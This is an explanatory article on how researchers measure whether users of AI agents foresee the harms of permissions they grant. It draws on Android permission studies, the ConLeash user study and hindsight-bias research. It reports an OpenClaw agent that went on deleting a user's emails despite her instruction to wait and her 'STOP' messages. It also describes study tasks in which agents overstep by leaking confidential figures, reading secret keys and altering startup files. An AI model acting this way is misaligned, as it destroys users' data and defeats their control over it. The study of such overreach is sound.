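# Measuring whether users of AI agents anticipate the harms of the actions they authorise

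## What it means to be aware of an agent's risks

An AI agent is a system that acts on files, accounts or websites for a user, as well as producing text. It can send a message, delete a folder or spend money. Before some of these actions, many agents show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny the action. A prompt gives users control only if they can tell what they are permitting, and a small body of research tries to measure whether they can. Researchers use "awareness of a risk" in different senses, which an accident from early 2026 helps to distinguish.

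Summer Yue directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. For some weeks she had been running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small test inbox, and it had worked well. In February 2026 she switched it to her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent started trashing mail. Her screenshots show her asking what it was doing at 6:00 pm, objecting at 6:01 and 6:02, and typing "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

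Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, posted about an OpenClaw agent deleting her emails. The post drew close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, and a speaker at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona told the audience that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The damage was probably smaller. In a later message to Yue, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

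Yue blamed compaction. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* explains that when a long session fills the model's context window, the text it can work from at one time, the system compresses or summarises the contents so that the session can continue. By her account, her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This seems to contradict her account, but the reply is poor evidence of what the context held during the deletions, because her question had just restated the instruction.

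### From an instruction to an effect

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) concludes from the incident that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. This matters for everything users might be expected to foresee.

Suppose a user types "email the quarterly financial report to our accountant". The model receives this request as text. The agent also has a list of tools, which are operations that outside services offer, each with a name, a description and a set of parameters. Many agents get this list through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to external systems. The model picks a tool, such as one that sends emails with attachments, and fills in the recipient, subject line and file. The application that runs the agent passes this completed request, known as a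 tool call, to the email service, which sends the report.

The permission prompt belongs just before the application passes the call on, but whether one appears and what it contains are largely up to the application. Under the protocol's specification, there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call, and applications "SHOULD" show the user the tool's inputs first. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, and the specification doesn't mandate any particular way of involving the user. So one application can display the accountant's address and the file name before sending the report, while another can send it without asking the user.

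Yue's instruction to wait stood at the start of this chain, as text that the model had to retain and follow. An approval gate stands near the end, as program code, and does its work whether or not the instruction is still in the context. OpenClaw has one for commands on the user's computer. As OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* sets out, users can have it prompt for every command, only for commands missing from a list of approved ones, or never. (In the posts that Willison and Hindustan Times quote, Yue discusses what she typed and not how she had set this gate.)

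The email prompt typically has one button for refusing and two for agreeing. "Allow Once" authorises only the call on the screen, with its one message, recipient and attachment. "Always Allow" creates a standing permission, an approval that also covers later actions. People can easily misjudge how many later actions it covers. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the permission attaches to the tool's name regardless of the parameters. A user who clicks "Always Allow" on an email to an accountant has then authorised every future email that the agent sends with that tool, to anybody, with any file attached.

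In their other example, a user approves a search of a sales folder for pricing data, and the same permission later lets the agent search the whole home directory. Some applications, including Claude Code, let the user tie a standing permission to one project folder. The permission then applies only while the agent is working in that project, but the tool can still search outside the folder. Reading and deleting files can also share a single tool name, in which case a permission granted for reading also covers deleting.

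The scope of standing permission differs in other products. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a browser extension in which users grant standing permission by website, and warns that the agent may then take unintended actions across the site.

| System | Single approval | Standing permission | Limits on the standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-level consent, as Li and colleagues describe it | One tool call | All later calls to the same tool, whatever the recipient, file or folder | None within the tool |
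| Claude in Chrome | One action on a website | Later actions on the same website | Prompts remain for downloads, for entering potentially sensitive information and for granting authorisations; purchases and permanent deletions stay off limits |
| OpenClaw's command approvals | One command | Later commands that match a stored pattern | The pattern can restrict the command's arguments, but need not; a setting can force a prompt every time |

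"Always" means different things in different systems, so a person who has learned its meaning in one can guess wrong in another. Anthropic's list of actions that still prompt the user, for instance, does not include sending a message from a webmail page as such, though it might cover typing something sensitive into the message. Predicting what a permission will allow therefore depends partly on knowing the product's rules, and researchers have to establish which rules applied before they can mark anyone's expectations as right or wrong.

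### Four things that studies call risk awareness

Papers on the subject use "awareness" and related terms to mean at least four things. The first is general concern, or how risky a person finds agents as a technology. The second is self-rated understanding, or how well a person thinks they understood a permission. The third is anticipation of a specific harm, such as expecting that an agent with standing permission to use email could send a confidential file to a stranger. The fourth is protective action, or what a person does to limit the damage, such as refusing a permission, choosing "Allow Once", narrowing a permission, or keeping the agent away from their real inbox.

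These are four separate things, and the example of four imaginary people at the email prompt shows how much these quantities can differ.

A teacher has only a general concern about AI agents. She says she finds them frightening, and admits she doesn't know what "Always Allow" covers. She clicks it because the accountant is waiting, without thinking of anything specific that could go wrong with the report.

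An office manager is relaxed about agents and certain that the button means the agent may always email the accountant. On a questionnaire, he would give his understanding the highest score. He does not expect the agent to email anyone else, so he sees no reason to hold back and clicks the button too.

Before clicking "Always Allow", a freelance designer could say that the agent might one day email the wrong file to a stranger. She clicks anyway because nothing in that mailbox would hurt her if it got out. She doesn't worry about agents in general, and she would rate her understanding of the permission system as poor because she has never looked at how it stores approvals. She is the only one of the four people who foresees the harm, but she makes the same choice as the teacher and the office manager.

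The last example is a clerk who chooses "Allow Once" every time because his employer has told staff to. Someone reading a log of decisions would think he was the most careful person in the office, but he has no harm in mind. He has no opinion about agents and could not say what the other button does.

Real people will mostly be mixtures, and those who are more concerned may well be more cautious on average. A study that records only one of the four cannot measure how closely concern and caution are related.

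In Yue's case, unlike the imaginary ones, whether she anticipated the harm depends on how the harm is described. She told the agent to wait for her approval, which suggests that she had thought of unapproved deletions. But she seems not to have foreseen that a large inbox could make the agent lose that instruction. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. She was aware of the harm if it is described as "the agent deletes mail without asking", but not if it is described as "the agent loses my instruction and then deletes mail". Any study that asks people whether they expected a harm has to choose how specifically to describe it, and the share who say yes will depend partly on that choice.

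### Stated awareness, demonstrated awareness and the gap

Stated awareness is what users report about their own understanding, confidence, concern or caution. Demonstrated awareness is the understanding they show through their decisions or through answers that a researcher can check against facts. General concern and self-rated understanding are always stated. Protective action is demonstrated if a researcher observes it and stated if the user only reports it. Anticipation can also be either. A user who says "I expected that" is reporting on themselves, while a user who predicts which emails a permission will let through gives an answer that a researcher can check.

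The awareness gap is the difference between stated and demonstrated awareness in the same people, about the same actions. Both the people and the actions must match. If people in one sample say they understand permissions and people in another click carelessly, the contrast may come from who was in each sample. If people say they are careful with agents in general and then approve one calendar entry without checking it, they may have judged that entry harmless.

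Suppose twenty people click "Always Allow" on the email prompt, and sixteen of them agree that they understood what they were authorising. The researcher then asks whether the agent can now send a different file to a new address without another prompt, and six people correctly answer that it can. Stated awareness is 80%, demonstrated awareness is 30%, and the gap is 50 percentage points. If four of the six correct answers came from people who had claimed to understand, then twelve people overrated themselves and two underrated themselves. These errors partly cancel, so the 50-point gap equals a net difference of ten people. A study can report both kinds of error only if it links each person's two answers. The 80% also depends on scoring, because questionnaires usually collect ratings from 1 to 5 and the researcher has to decide whether a 3 counts as a claim to understand.

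For some purposes, users' decisions are better evidence than their ratings, but inferring understanding from a click can mislead in both directions. An approval does not prove ignorance, because the user may have seen the risk and accepted it, as the designer did. Yan distinguishes whether the user's task called for an action from whether the user wanted the agent to take it. Booking a ride to the airport may be part of the task, but the user may still want the agent to ask first. Conversely, a user may want an action that counts as overreach, meaning one outside what they asked for or meant to authorise, once the prompt describes it. Approving it then expresses a real preference.

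Nor does careless clicking establish that the person misunderstood the button. When Li and colleagues screened the 16 participants in their user study, 13 said that they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away, and only 3 said that they read prompts carefully. This is good reason to doubt that approvals reflect much thought about the action on the screen. But some of the 13 may have known exactly how broad the permission was and wanted the quiet more. (The figures are also self-reports from a small group, and the screening question ran from "never" to "always", so the 13 may include people who do it only now and then.)

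Refusing an action is also weak evidence that a user understands its risks. Someone who denies every request blocks the accountant's report along with every dangerous email. A researcher who counted only the dangerous actions would give this person a perfect score. Yan's study avoids this mistake by reporting both the share of overreach that each permission design blocked and the share of necessary actions that it allowed.

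### The two main instruments

The post-task questionnaire is the older and simpler tool. After using an agent, participants rate statements about their understanding, control and trust. Li and colleagues had participants rate "I understood what I was authorizing when I clicked the option" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Participants also rated whether they had felt comfortable that later operations stayed within what they intended. Both items measure a feeling, which may not match what the agent was free to do. In Yan's study, participants reported high control even under the permission design that allowed the most overreach.

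A retrospective risk scenario is a short description, shown after a task, of a harm that a permission could lead to, with questions about whether the user expected it. In Li and colleagues' version, each scenario starts from an "Always Allow" grant that goes wrong in a specific way. Participants answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether they had expected it, then rate their concern from 1 to 5. This ties the answer to a specific harm, which a general rating of understanding cannot do. However, participants are reporting an earlier state of mind after the researcher has described the danger to them. A participant who had never thought of the harm may find it obvious on reading it and answer "yes". Another who had a vague sense of it may assume the researchers consider it surprising and answer "no". The concern rating has a similar weakness, because people who have just read about a leak of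 confidential files will tend to call it worrying, whatever they felt when they granted the permission.

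## How phone permission studies measured attention, understanding and surprise

Long before AI agents existed, researchers asked whether people know what they are permitting. Three studies between 2012 and 2021 tested this with Android users, each using a different method. Phones and permission prompts have changed since, so the studies' methods are now of more interest than their figures.

### Looking, understanding and refusing

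In 2011, Android users installing an app saw a list of the permissions it requested and could either accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) examined this list using a model from research on warnings, in which people must notice a warning, understand it, believe it and care about it before they act on it. If they fail at any step, the later ones don't matter. The researchers tested attention, comprehension and behaviour separately. They left out belief and motivation because most people had already failed at the earlier steps.

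The researchers recruited 308 Android users for an online survey through advertisements inside apps, and interviewed 25 people from the San Francisco Bay Area in a coffee shop. The interviewees thought the study was about how they chose apps. The interviewers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention their interest in security until the end.

To measure attention, Felt and colleagues asked survey respondents what they had looked at before their last download, and 17.5% ticked "permissions". They also tested attention more directly in interviews. Participants installed a coupon app on their own phones while thinking aloud, and once they had passed the permissions page, the interviewer asked them to describe it. Of 24 people, 4 had looked at the permissions, 10 had not looked but knew the page listed them, and 10 did not know this. Four out of 24 is also 17%, but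 the agreement is partly luck, since the 95% confidence interval for so small a group runs from 5% to 37%.

To measure comprehension, each survey respondent was shown three permission warnings, drawn at random from eleven, and ticked what each one would let an app do. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. Of all answers, 21% were right, though 53% contained at least one correct option. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right.

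The interviewees did somewhat better when they described the permissions of an app they already used, with 39% of descriptions correct on average. But when the interviewer asked whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge, nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

The text message question was hard because it required people to reason about permissions missing from the list. Users can't tell that an app is unable to send texts unless they know that Android has a separate permission for sending them. One participant with some Android programming experience got it wrong for this reason. Large category headings caused other errors. The permission to place phone calls was listed under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents thought it allowed credit card charges (27) as thought it allowed calls (30).

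Both groups answered the same question about their behaviour: "Have you ever not installed an app because of permissions?" In the survey, 57% said yes. In the interviews, the interviewers asked anyone who said yes which app it was and what they had objected to, and only 5 of 25 people could give details. The two samples contained different people, so this difference is not an awareness gap as defined earlier. The survey respondents had also just taken a quiz about permissions, which may have made them more likely to say yes. Still, the difference is a reason to distrust people's reports of their own caution when nobody asks for details.

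The interviews also show that the three measures did not always agree for the same person. Of the five people who had refused an app, one could not describe any permission correctly and another described only two out of seven. Five people had noticed permissions and understood them reasonably well, but only two of them had ever refused an app. The numbers are tiny, but a researcher who had recorded only refusals would have misjudged which people were well informed.

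Felt and colleagues also measured general concern about privacy, using three standard survey questions that put 42 respondents in the most concerned group. These respondents were more likely than the rest to say that they had looked at permissions (40.5% against 13.9%) and that they had refused an app (73.8% against 53.9%), but there was no significant difference in quiz scores between the two groups.

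### Questions about a user's own week

Felt and colleagues could ask people what a permission meant, but they couldn't ask whether a particular use of it had surprised them, because they had no record of apps using permissions. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues modified Android to log every request for a protected resource. They lent phones running this version to 36 people, who used them as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. About three quarters came while the person had no visible sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off.

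During the week, the phones took screenshots at random moments when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, such as reading the phone's location or text messages. At the end of the week, each participant went through 10 to 15 of these screenshots on a laptop in a private room. The researchers had considered questioning people during the week, but worried that this would reveal the study's interest in security and change how people behaved.

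Participants first said what they had been doing when the phone took the screenshot, and guessed from a list what the app had been accessing. They learned the answer on the next page, then rated how much they had expected the access, from 1 to 5, and said whether they would have prevented it. The guess is demonstrated awareness because it can be checked against the log. The order of the questions matters because participants gave the rating, which is stated awareness, after they had learned the answer.

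| | App visible to the user | App in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Requests shown | 243 | 180 |
| Correct guesses | 44% | 29% |
| Average expectation, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Requests people would have blocked | 29% | 43% |

The list had one right answer and four wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For background apps, participants did only slightly better than that, yet once they knew what the accesses were, they rated their expectation of them at the middle of the scale. This suggests that people overestimate afterwards how much they had expected, although a person can also find an access unsurprising without having thought of it first. Measuring this properly would require knowing how often a high rating followed a wrong guess, but Wijesekera and colleagues report only the separate averages.

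Participants would have blocked 35% of the requests, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. The requests they wanted to block averaged 2.3 on the expectation scale, compared with 3.2 for the ones they would have allowed. The most common objection was that the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. As in the earlier survey, general attitudes explained little; scores on two privacy questionnaires had no significant correlation with how much people wanted to block.

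Asking participants about a recorded moment from their own phone use is a stronger method than asking about an invented event. In one such moment, a participant was playing solitaire when the music app Spotify, which was not on the screen, scanned for nearby wifi networks. Such a scan can reveal where a phone is. The participant has a screenshot to remind them what they were doing, knows how much Spotify matters to them, and is judging access to their own location. Their guess about what the app did can also be checked against what it actually did, which is impossible with an invented event.

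There is also the matter of who chooses the event. The author of a scenario decides how alarming to make it, and the share of people who say they were surprised depends heavily on that decision. Wijesekera and colleagues sampled from what had happened, with a method designed to cover a broad range of apps and permissions, so dull requests came up along with worrying ones. A blocking rate of 35% therefore means something that a reaction to one hand-picked story does not. (It isn't quite the rate for all sensitive requests, since sampling for breadth gives rare combinations more weight than they had in the log.)

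The method still has weaknesses. Blocking a request on a questionnaire has no consequences, while blocking it on a real phone might break the app. The researchers also acknowledge that participants might have allowed more requests if they had understood why an app needed the data. Because the questions come from a log, they can only cover things that happened. If no app did anything seriously harmful that week, the study can't show whether participants would have anticipated such harm.

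### Expectations around real decisions

From version 6.0, Android asked for sensitive permissions while an app was running, which gave researchers real decisions to study. For *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions* (2021), Cao, Xia and colleagues recruited 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, who kept a monitoring app on their phones for 30 days. The app recorded 36,152 permission decisions and followed about 30% of them with a short survey. The survey's questions about the reasons for a decision came from an earlier study by Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, who had surveyed 157 people immediately after their decisions.

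Cao and colleagues measured expectation at two points. Right after installing an app, participants ticked the permissions they thought it required. Later, after allowing or denying a permission request from the app, they answered yes or no to whether they had expected it.

Participants' predictions at installation were poor, mostly because they ticked too many permissions. Location was the permission they predicted best. Out of every 100 cases in which a participant expected a location request or an app made one, 20 were correct predictions, 12 were requests the participant had not predicted, and 68 were predictions that didn't come true. Some of the 68 may have been reasonable guesses about features the participant never opened. But a study that counted only the requests apps made would have greatly overstated participants' accuracy, because someone who ticks every box never misses a request.

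After each decision, people were asked whether they had expected the request, and 72% of the time they said they had. They denied 26.9% of the requests they called unexpected and 12.2% of the ones they called expected. The difference remained when Cao and colleagues controlled for country, type of permission, privacy attitudes and other factors. This is better evidence than the blocking answers from 2015, because people were making real choices on their own phones. But it doesn't establish that surprise causes refusal. People answered the question about expectation after they had made the decision and been asked for their reasons, so someone who had just refused a request may have been more inclined to call it unexpected.

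In 25% of the cases with both measurements, the participant had not predicted the permission at installation but later said they had expected the request. Cao and colleagues attribute this to what people learned by using the app. That is plausible, since someone who taps a microphone icon has good reason to expect a microphone request. However, hindsight would produce the same pattern, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

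People also did not always want what they had approved. In 24% of the surveyed approvals, participants said they would have preferred to grant the permission temporarily. The denial rate was 7.1% when an app explained its request and 15.4% when it did not, but Cao and colleagues did not test whether the explanations left people better informed. Other work suggests that permission prompts shown while an app was in use did not eliminate the misunderstandings found in 2012. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, which drew on interviews, surveys and the settings of 4,636 Android users, identified several common misunderstandings.

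Frequent approval isn't necessarily careless, either. Among participants with more than ten recorded decisions, 29% scored high on privacy concern but denied permissions less often than average. Cao and colleagues suspect that some of these people choose their apps carefully and so have less to refuse. They note that the more concerned participants were slightly better at predicting permissions at installation. Sven Bugiel and his co-authors (2026) found some support for this idea in interviews with 19 American Android users, whose permission choices took shape well before the prompt, as they discovered and compared apps.

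### From apps to agents

Much of this approach also works for AI agents. Researchers can check separately whether people read an agent's permission prompts, whether they can say what a prompt allows, and whether they ever refuse. The application that runs an agent handles every tool call, so it can keep the kind of log that Wijesekera and colleagues had to modify Android to get. Researchers could sample calls from that log, including harmless ones, and ask users to guess what the agent did before showing them the actual calls.

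Marking users' answers is harder for agents than for Android permissions. Felt and colleagues could write an answer key because an Android permission names a fixed resource. Permission to read the calendar does not include adding events to it, whichever app has the permission. An agent with permission to use a tool chooses its actions, recipients and arguments as it works. An app with permission to send texts could also send them to anyone, but its developer decided beforehand what it would do with that permission, while an agent works this out from the user's request and whatever it reads along the way. When interviewees asked for clarification, Felt and colleagues explained that they meant whether an app *can* send messages, not whether it *does*. Both questions are worth asking about an agent, but a researcher can look up only the answer to the first in the product's rules.

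When phone users were surprised, it was usually because an app had accessed a resource at all, as when a music player scanned for wifi. But a user who has asked an agent to email a report already expects it to use email, so researchers have to name the recipient and the attachment when they ask whether the action was surprising.

A standing permission applies one answer to later requests, which the user might have answered differently. Wijesekera and colleagues sometimes asked a participant twice about the same app and permission, and the two decisions about whether to block the request matched only 51.3% of the time. They matched 83.5% of the time when the app was also visible on both occasions or hidden on both. So on a phone, one answer was a fair guide to the next when the app, the permission and the app's visibility were all the same. An agent's calls to a single tool can vary far more,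 so one approval is probably a weaker guide to what the user would want next time.

Finally, the harms that matter most may be too rare to appear in anyone's log. If an agent behaves well for a week, the log won't contain a misdirected report that researchers can ask the user about. To study whether users foresee that mistake, researchers have to invent an example, as Li and colleagues did.

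## Risk scenarios shown after the task in the ConLeash study

ConLeash is a program by Li and colleagues that sits between an agent and its tools. It limits each "Always Allow" to a boundary, such as reading files in one project, and prompts the user again when the agent crosses it. The researchers compared it with ordinary permission prompts in a study of 16 people. At the end of each session, they described four ways an "Always Allow" could go wrong and asked whether the participant had expected them. Most participants said they had not.

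### An hour of permission prompts

The participants came from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn. Nine of the 16 used AI agents at least once a day, so the group was fairly experienced. Each person got $25 for a video call of about an hour, which one of the authors moderated.

The session began with the screening questionnaire, in which only 3 people said that they read prompts carefully and decide each time. The other options were usually clicking "Allow" quickly, often using "Always Allow" to avoid interruptions, and "It depends on the situation". The 3 may be an undercount, because someone who skims harmless prompts and studies worrying ones would pick "It depends". The questionnaire also included a more specific question about how often people read the file path or web address in a prompt, but Li and colleagues do not report the answers.

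Participants then spent about 40 minutes on tasks. In six of these, they answered permission prompts while the software replayed tool calls that an agent had made earlier. Each person did three of the six with ordinary prompts, which offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow", and three with ConLeash. Li and colleagues varied which tasks went with which interface and which interface came first, so that neither easier tasks nor practice would favour one interface.

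Two of the six tasks were harmless. In the other four, the agent did what the user had asked and then went further:

- In the email task, the agent sent a project update to a team at Acme Corp, as requested, and then sent confidential revenue figures to two people at other companies.
- In the Slack task, it posted a meeting summary in the engineering channel, then posted personal and budget data in other channels and internal figures in one that a client could read.
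- In the coding task, it fixed a bug, then read a secret key and changed a file that runs when the user opens a terminal.
- In the terminal task, the user only wanted to look at a project's files, and the agent went on to edit and delete files, contact the internet and install software.

Three more tasks used a live agent and tested only ConLeash. Participants first wrote a rule in their own words, such as never sending a tax form to anyone, and then worked with the agent while ConLeash enforced the rule. ConLeash handled 45 of the 48 rules correctly. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret.

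Only then did participants fill in the post-task questionnaire, which contained ratings of both interfaces, the risk scenarios and some open questions.

### The scenarios and the ratings

In each scenario, the agent overreached in one respect: effect, destination, scope or data sensitivity. Li and colleagues do not print the scenarios, but the overreach in their tasks gives an idea of what each type involves.

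| What changes | What the user had in mind | What the agent goes on to do |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Read project files | Delete or edit files |
| Destination | Post in the engineering channel | Post in a channel that a client can read |
| Scope | Work inside the project folder | Change a settings file elsewhere on the computer |
| Data sensitivity | Read source code | Read a secret key |

Most participants answered "no" to the question "Did you expect this to happen?", and the median concern was 5 ("extremely") in all four scenarios.

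The same people had rated their agreement with four statements about each interface, also from 1 to 5. These are the medians:

| Statement | Ordinary prompts | ConLeash | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understood what I was authorising | 4 | 5 | 0.032 |
| The prompts were not overly disruptive | 3 | 4 | 0.005 |
| I could decide quickly | 3 | 4 | 0.013 |
| I felt comfortable that later actions stayed within what I intended | 3 | 5 | below 0.001 |

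A one-sided test checks for a difference in one direction only, here an advantage for ConLeash. A two-sided test would double the p-value for understanding to 0.064, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. So the evidence that people felt they understood ConLeash better is rather weak, while the evidence on whether later actions stayed within bounds is much stronger.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that people who said they understood what they were authorising did not expect where it could lead. Among 16 people, a median of 4 means that at least eight rated their understanding of the ordinary prompts at 4 or 5, and a majority saying "no" to a scenario means that at least nine did not expect it. Those two groups could have only one person in common. The real overlap is probably larger, but Li and colleagues do not report which ratings and scenario answers came from the same person.

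The scenarios also differed from the rating because they all involved "Always Allow", whereas participants rated their understanding of whichever options they had clicked. With ordinary prompts, only 13.3% of decisions were "Always Allow". Much of the rating may therefore reflect decisions about a single action, which are easier to understand.

The 13.3% is compatible with 13 people saying that they use "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, because clicking it removes the decisions that would have followed. If one person clicks "Always Allow" on the first of ten calls to a tool, and another clicks "Allow" on each of ten calls, "Always Allow" accounts for one decision in eleven, or 9%, even though half the people chose it and half the calls ran under it. Participants may also have behaved more carefully than usual because a researcher was watching.

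Participants gave ordinary prompts a median of 4 for understanding but only 3 on the last statement, about whether they were comfortable that later actions had stayed within what they intended. Someone who knew exactly how much the button allowed might give the same ratings.

Such a person could still say "no" to the scenarios, because "expect" can refer to what an agent is able to do or to what it is likely to do. Felt and colleagues had to tell their interviewees that they meant what an app *can* do, not what it does. A man who lends his neighbour a house key knows that she can walk into any room, but he would still be surprised to find her reading his letters. If some ConLeash participants took "expect" to mean what an agent is likely to do, their "no" was a judgement about how agents behave and does not show that they misunderstood the permission.

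The rating and the scenario answer both measure stated awareness, so the difference between them is not an awareness gap. Li and colleagues had the data to measure one, because they knew which calls in their tasks were overreach and their software logged every decision. They could have counted how many people approved the emails to the two outsiders, and compared each person's miss rate with that person's ratings. They report how often people chose "Always Allow", but not how often people approved the overreach.

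### Which way hindsight pushes the answers

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff demonstrated it with students in Israel, who read short passages about events they were unlikely to know about.

One passage was about the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. It described the terrain, the weather and the strengths of each side, but not the result. Some students read only this. Others read it with a final sentence giving one of three outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory or a stalemate. All of them then estimated, from the passage, how likely each possible outcome had been.

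Students who had read that the British won gave a British victory an average probability of 57.2%, compared with 33.8% among students who hadn't read an ending. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like this, using four events. In every one, students who had read an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and this held for false endings as well as true ones.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students an outcome and told them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than before. He also describes a study in which people made predictions about President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When they later tried to remember their predictions, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. The participants in the ConLeash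 study had a harder task, since they had to recall an expectation they had never written down and might never have formed.

Hindsight bias should push people towards answering "yes, I expected this". If it affected the answers, some of the people who said "yes" or "maybe" had not thought of the harm beforehand, and more people failed to anticipate it than the answers suggest. This makes the finding that most people said "no" somewhat more convincing.

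The effect may have been small, though. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reading an outcome on average roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. Someone who would have put the chance of a misdirected email at 10% would put it at about 18% after reading the scenario, and would presumably still say they hadn't expected it. Even the largest shift in the experiment, which multiplied the odds by 3.5, would raise 10% only to 28%. A bias of this size would mostly change the answers of people who were already close to saying "yes" or "maybe".

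Researchers also disagree about how reliably the bias appears. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, a 2025 look back at Fischhoff's paper, reports that studies have found it in a wide variety of experimental and real settings. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science group's atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's paper and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an effect of only 0.12 across all their comparisons combined. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, has a very similar topic and summary to Seda's study, so it may not be independent evidence.

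A newer study addresses a question closer to the one Li and colleagues asked. In *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, Blank, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether scientists who register their predictions in advance are less prone to hindsight bias about their own results, and found no relationship. They also conclude, in a passage Rubin quotes in a newsletter, that psychologists have overestimated how general the bias is.

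The wish to avoid blame also works in the opposite direction. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, distinguishes three beliefs: "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". The question in the ConLeash study is mostly about the third, which depends most on how people want to see themselves. When people felt in control of something that went wrong, they tend to claim that they could never have seen it coming, because this clears them of blame, whereas bystanders, as with an election defeat, tend to claim that they knew all along.

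Participants would therefore have a reason to answer "no" if they imagined having clicked "Always Allow" themselves, and "yes" if they imagined somebody else clicking it. The wording of the scenarios could push them towards either answer, so readers who don't have that wording cannot assume that hindsight bias made the result conservative. Reminding participants to ignore what they had just read would not have solved this problem, since *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warning people about the bias makes no discernible difference.

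### Answering a researcher on a video call

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression on the person asking. Hindsight bias, which affects what people believe about their earlier selves, can influence the same answer. Fischhoff noted that it is flattering to believe, or to lead others to believe, that one would have known all along.

In the ConLeash study, participants gave their answers to one of the tool's creators. Saying they had expected the overreach would make them look shrewd. But after an hour with a tool designed to catch overreach, they could easily guess that the researchers hoped to hear it was unexpected, so a cooperative participant had a reason to say "no". It is unclear which pressure was stronger. On the concern question, both pressures favoured a high rating, because being extremely worried about leaked data sounds responsible and also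 supports the case for the tool.

Another answer suggests that participants may have been inclined to agree with the interviewer. Li and colleagues asked them to imagine a disagreement between ConLeash and Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model decides whether an action needs the user's approval. Auto mode had classified the action as safe, while ConLeash would have prompted the user. All 16 participants sided with ConLeash. Some gave sensible reasons, including one who would rather be bothered than suffer a catastrophe. But asking first sounds careful, and participants were giving that answer to someone who had built the tool.

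However, 13 participants had admitted to an unflattering habit, dismissing prompts with "Always Allow". They were asked about this before they had seen ConLeash, and many people would recognise the habit in themselves, so it may have been easier to admit than failing to see a danger.

Felt and colleagues reduced this problem in their phone interviews by not mentioning their interest in security until the end. Li and colleagues could hardly have done the same, because their participants spent the whole session answering permission prompts.

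### What participants had already seen

Before reading the scenarios, each participant had completed all four replayed tasks in which the agent overreached, used ConLeash, and written their own rules about what an agent must never do. So they were already familiar with the idea of an agent sending data to an outsider.

The question "Did you expect this to happen?" is hard to interpret because participants could have answered for when they clicked a button, for the start of the session or for just before they read the scenario. The earlier tasks should have made the harms easier to anticipate, so it is surprising that most said "no" if they meant what they expected at the end. Perhaps they were thinking of how they had used agents before the study. If so, their answers were about permissions that nobody recorded, in products that may have had different rules.

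The timing also affects the understanding rating. Participants rated the ordinary prompts only after using both interfaces, with six tasks in ConLeash and three without it. The contrast may have made the ordinary prompts look vaguer, in which case people who had seen only those prompts might have rated their understanding above 4. Switching the order of the interfaces doesn't solve this, since everyone had used both before giving any ratings.

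### No room above 5 and nothing harmless to compare

The concern ratings cluster at the top of the scale. With 16 participants and a maximum rating of 5, a median of 5 means that at least nine people, and possibly all 16, gave the highest rating. Two scenarios could therefore have the same median even if one worried people much more than the other, so the ratings can't be used to tell whether a leaked key alarmed participants more than a deleted file.

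The study also had no baseline for judging whether a concern rating was high, because all four scenarios described harm. Li and colleagues could have added a harmless scenario, in which a user clicks "Always Allow" on an email to an accountant and the agent later sends the accountant the next quarter's report as well. Most people should expect this and rate their concern at 1 or 2. If they rated it 4 instead, the 5s for the harmful scenarios would be little evidence of concern about those particular dangers.

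Answers about expectation also need a harmless scenario for comparison. Suppose 60% of participants said "no" when asked whether they expected a harmful scenario. If 55% also said "no" to the harmless one, the obvious explanation would be that people call an event unexpected when a researcher presents it as a story about permissions. If only 5% did, participants would at least have been telling the two apart. Wijesekera and colleagues could make this kind of comparison in their phone study because their log included ordinary requests as well as worrying ones.

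### How many people are "most"?

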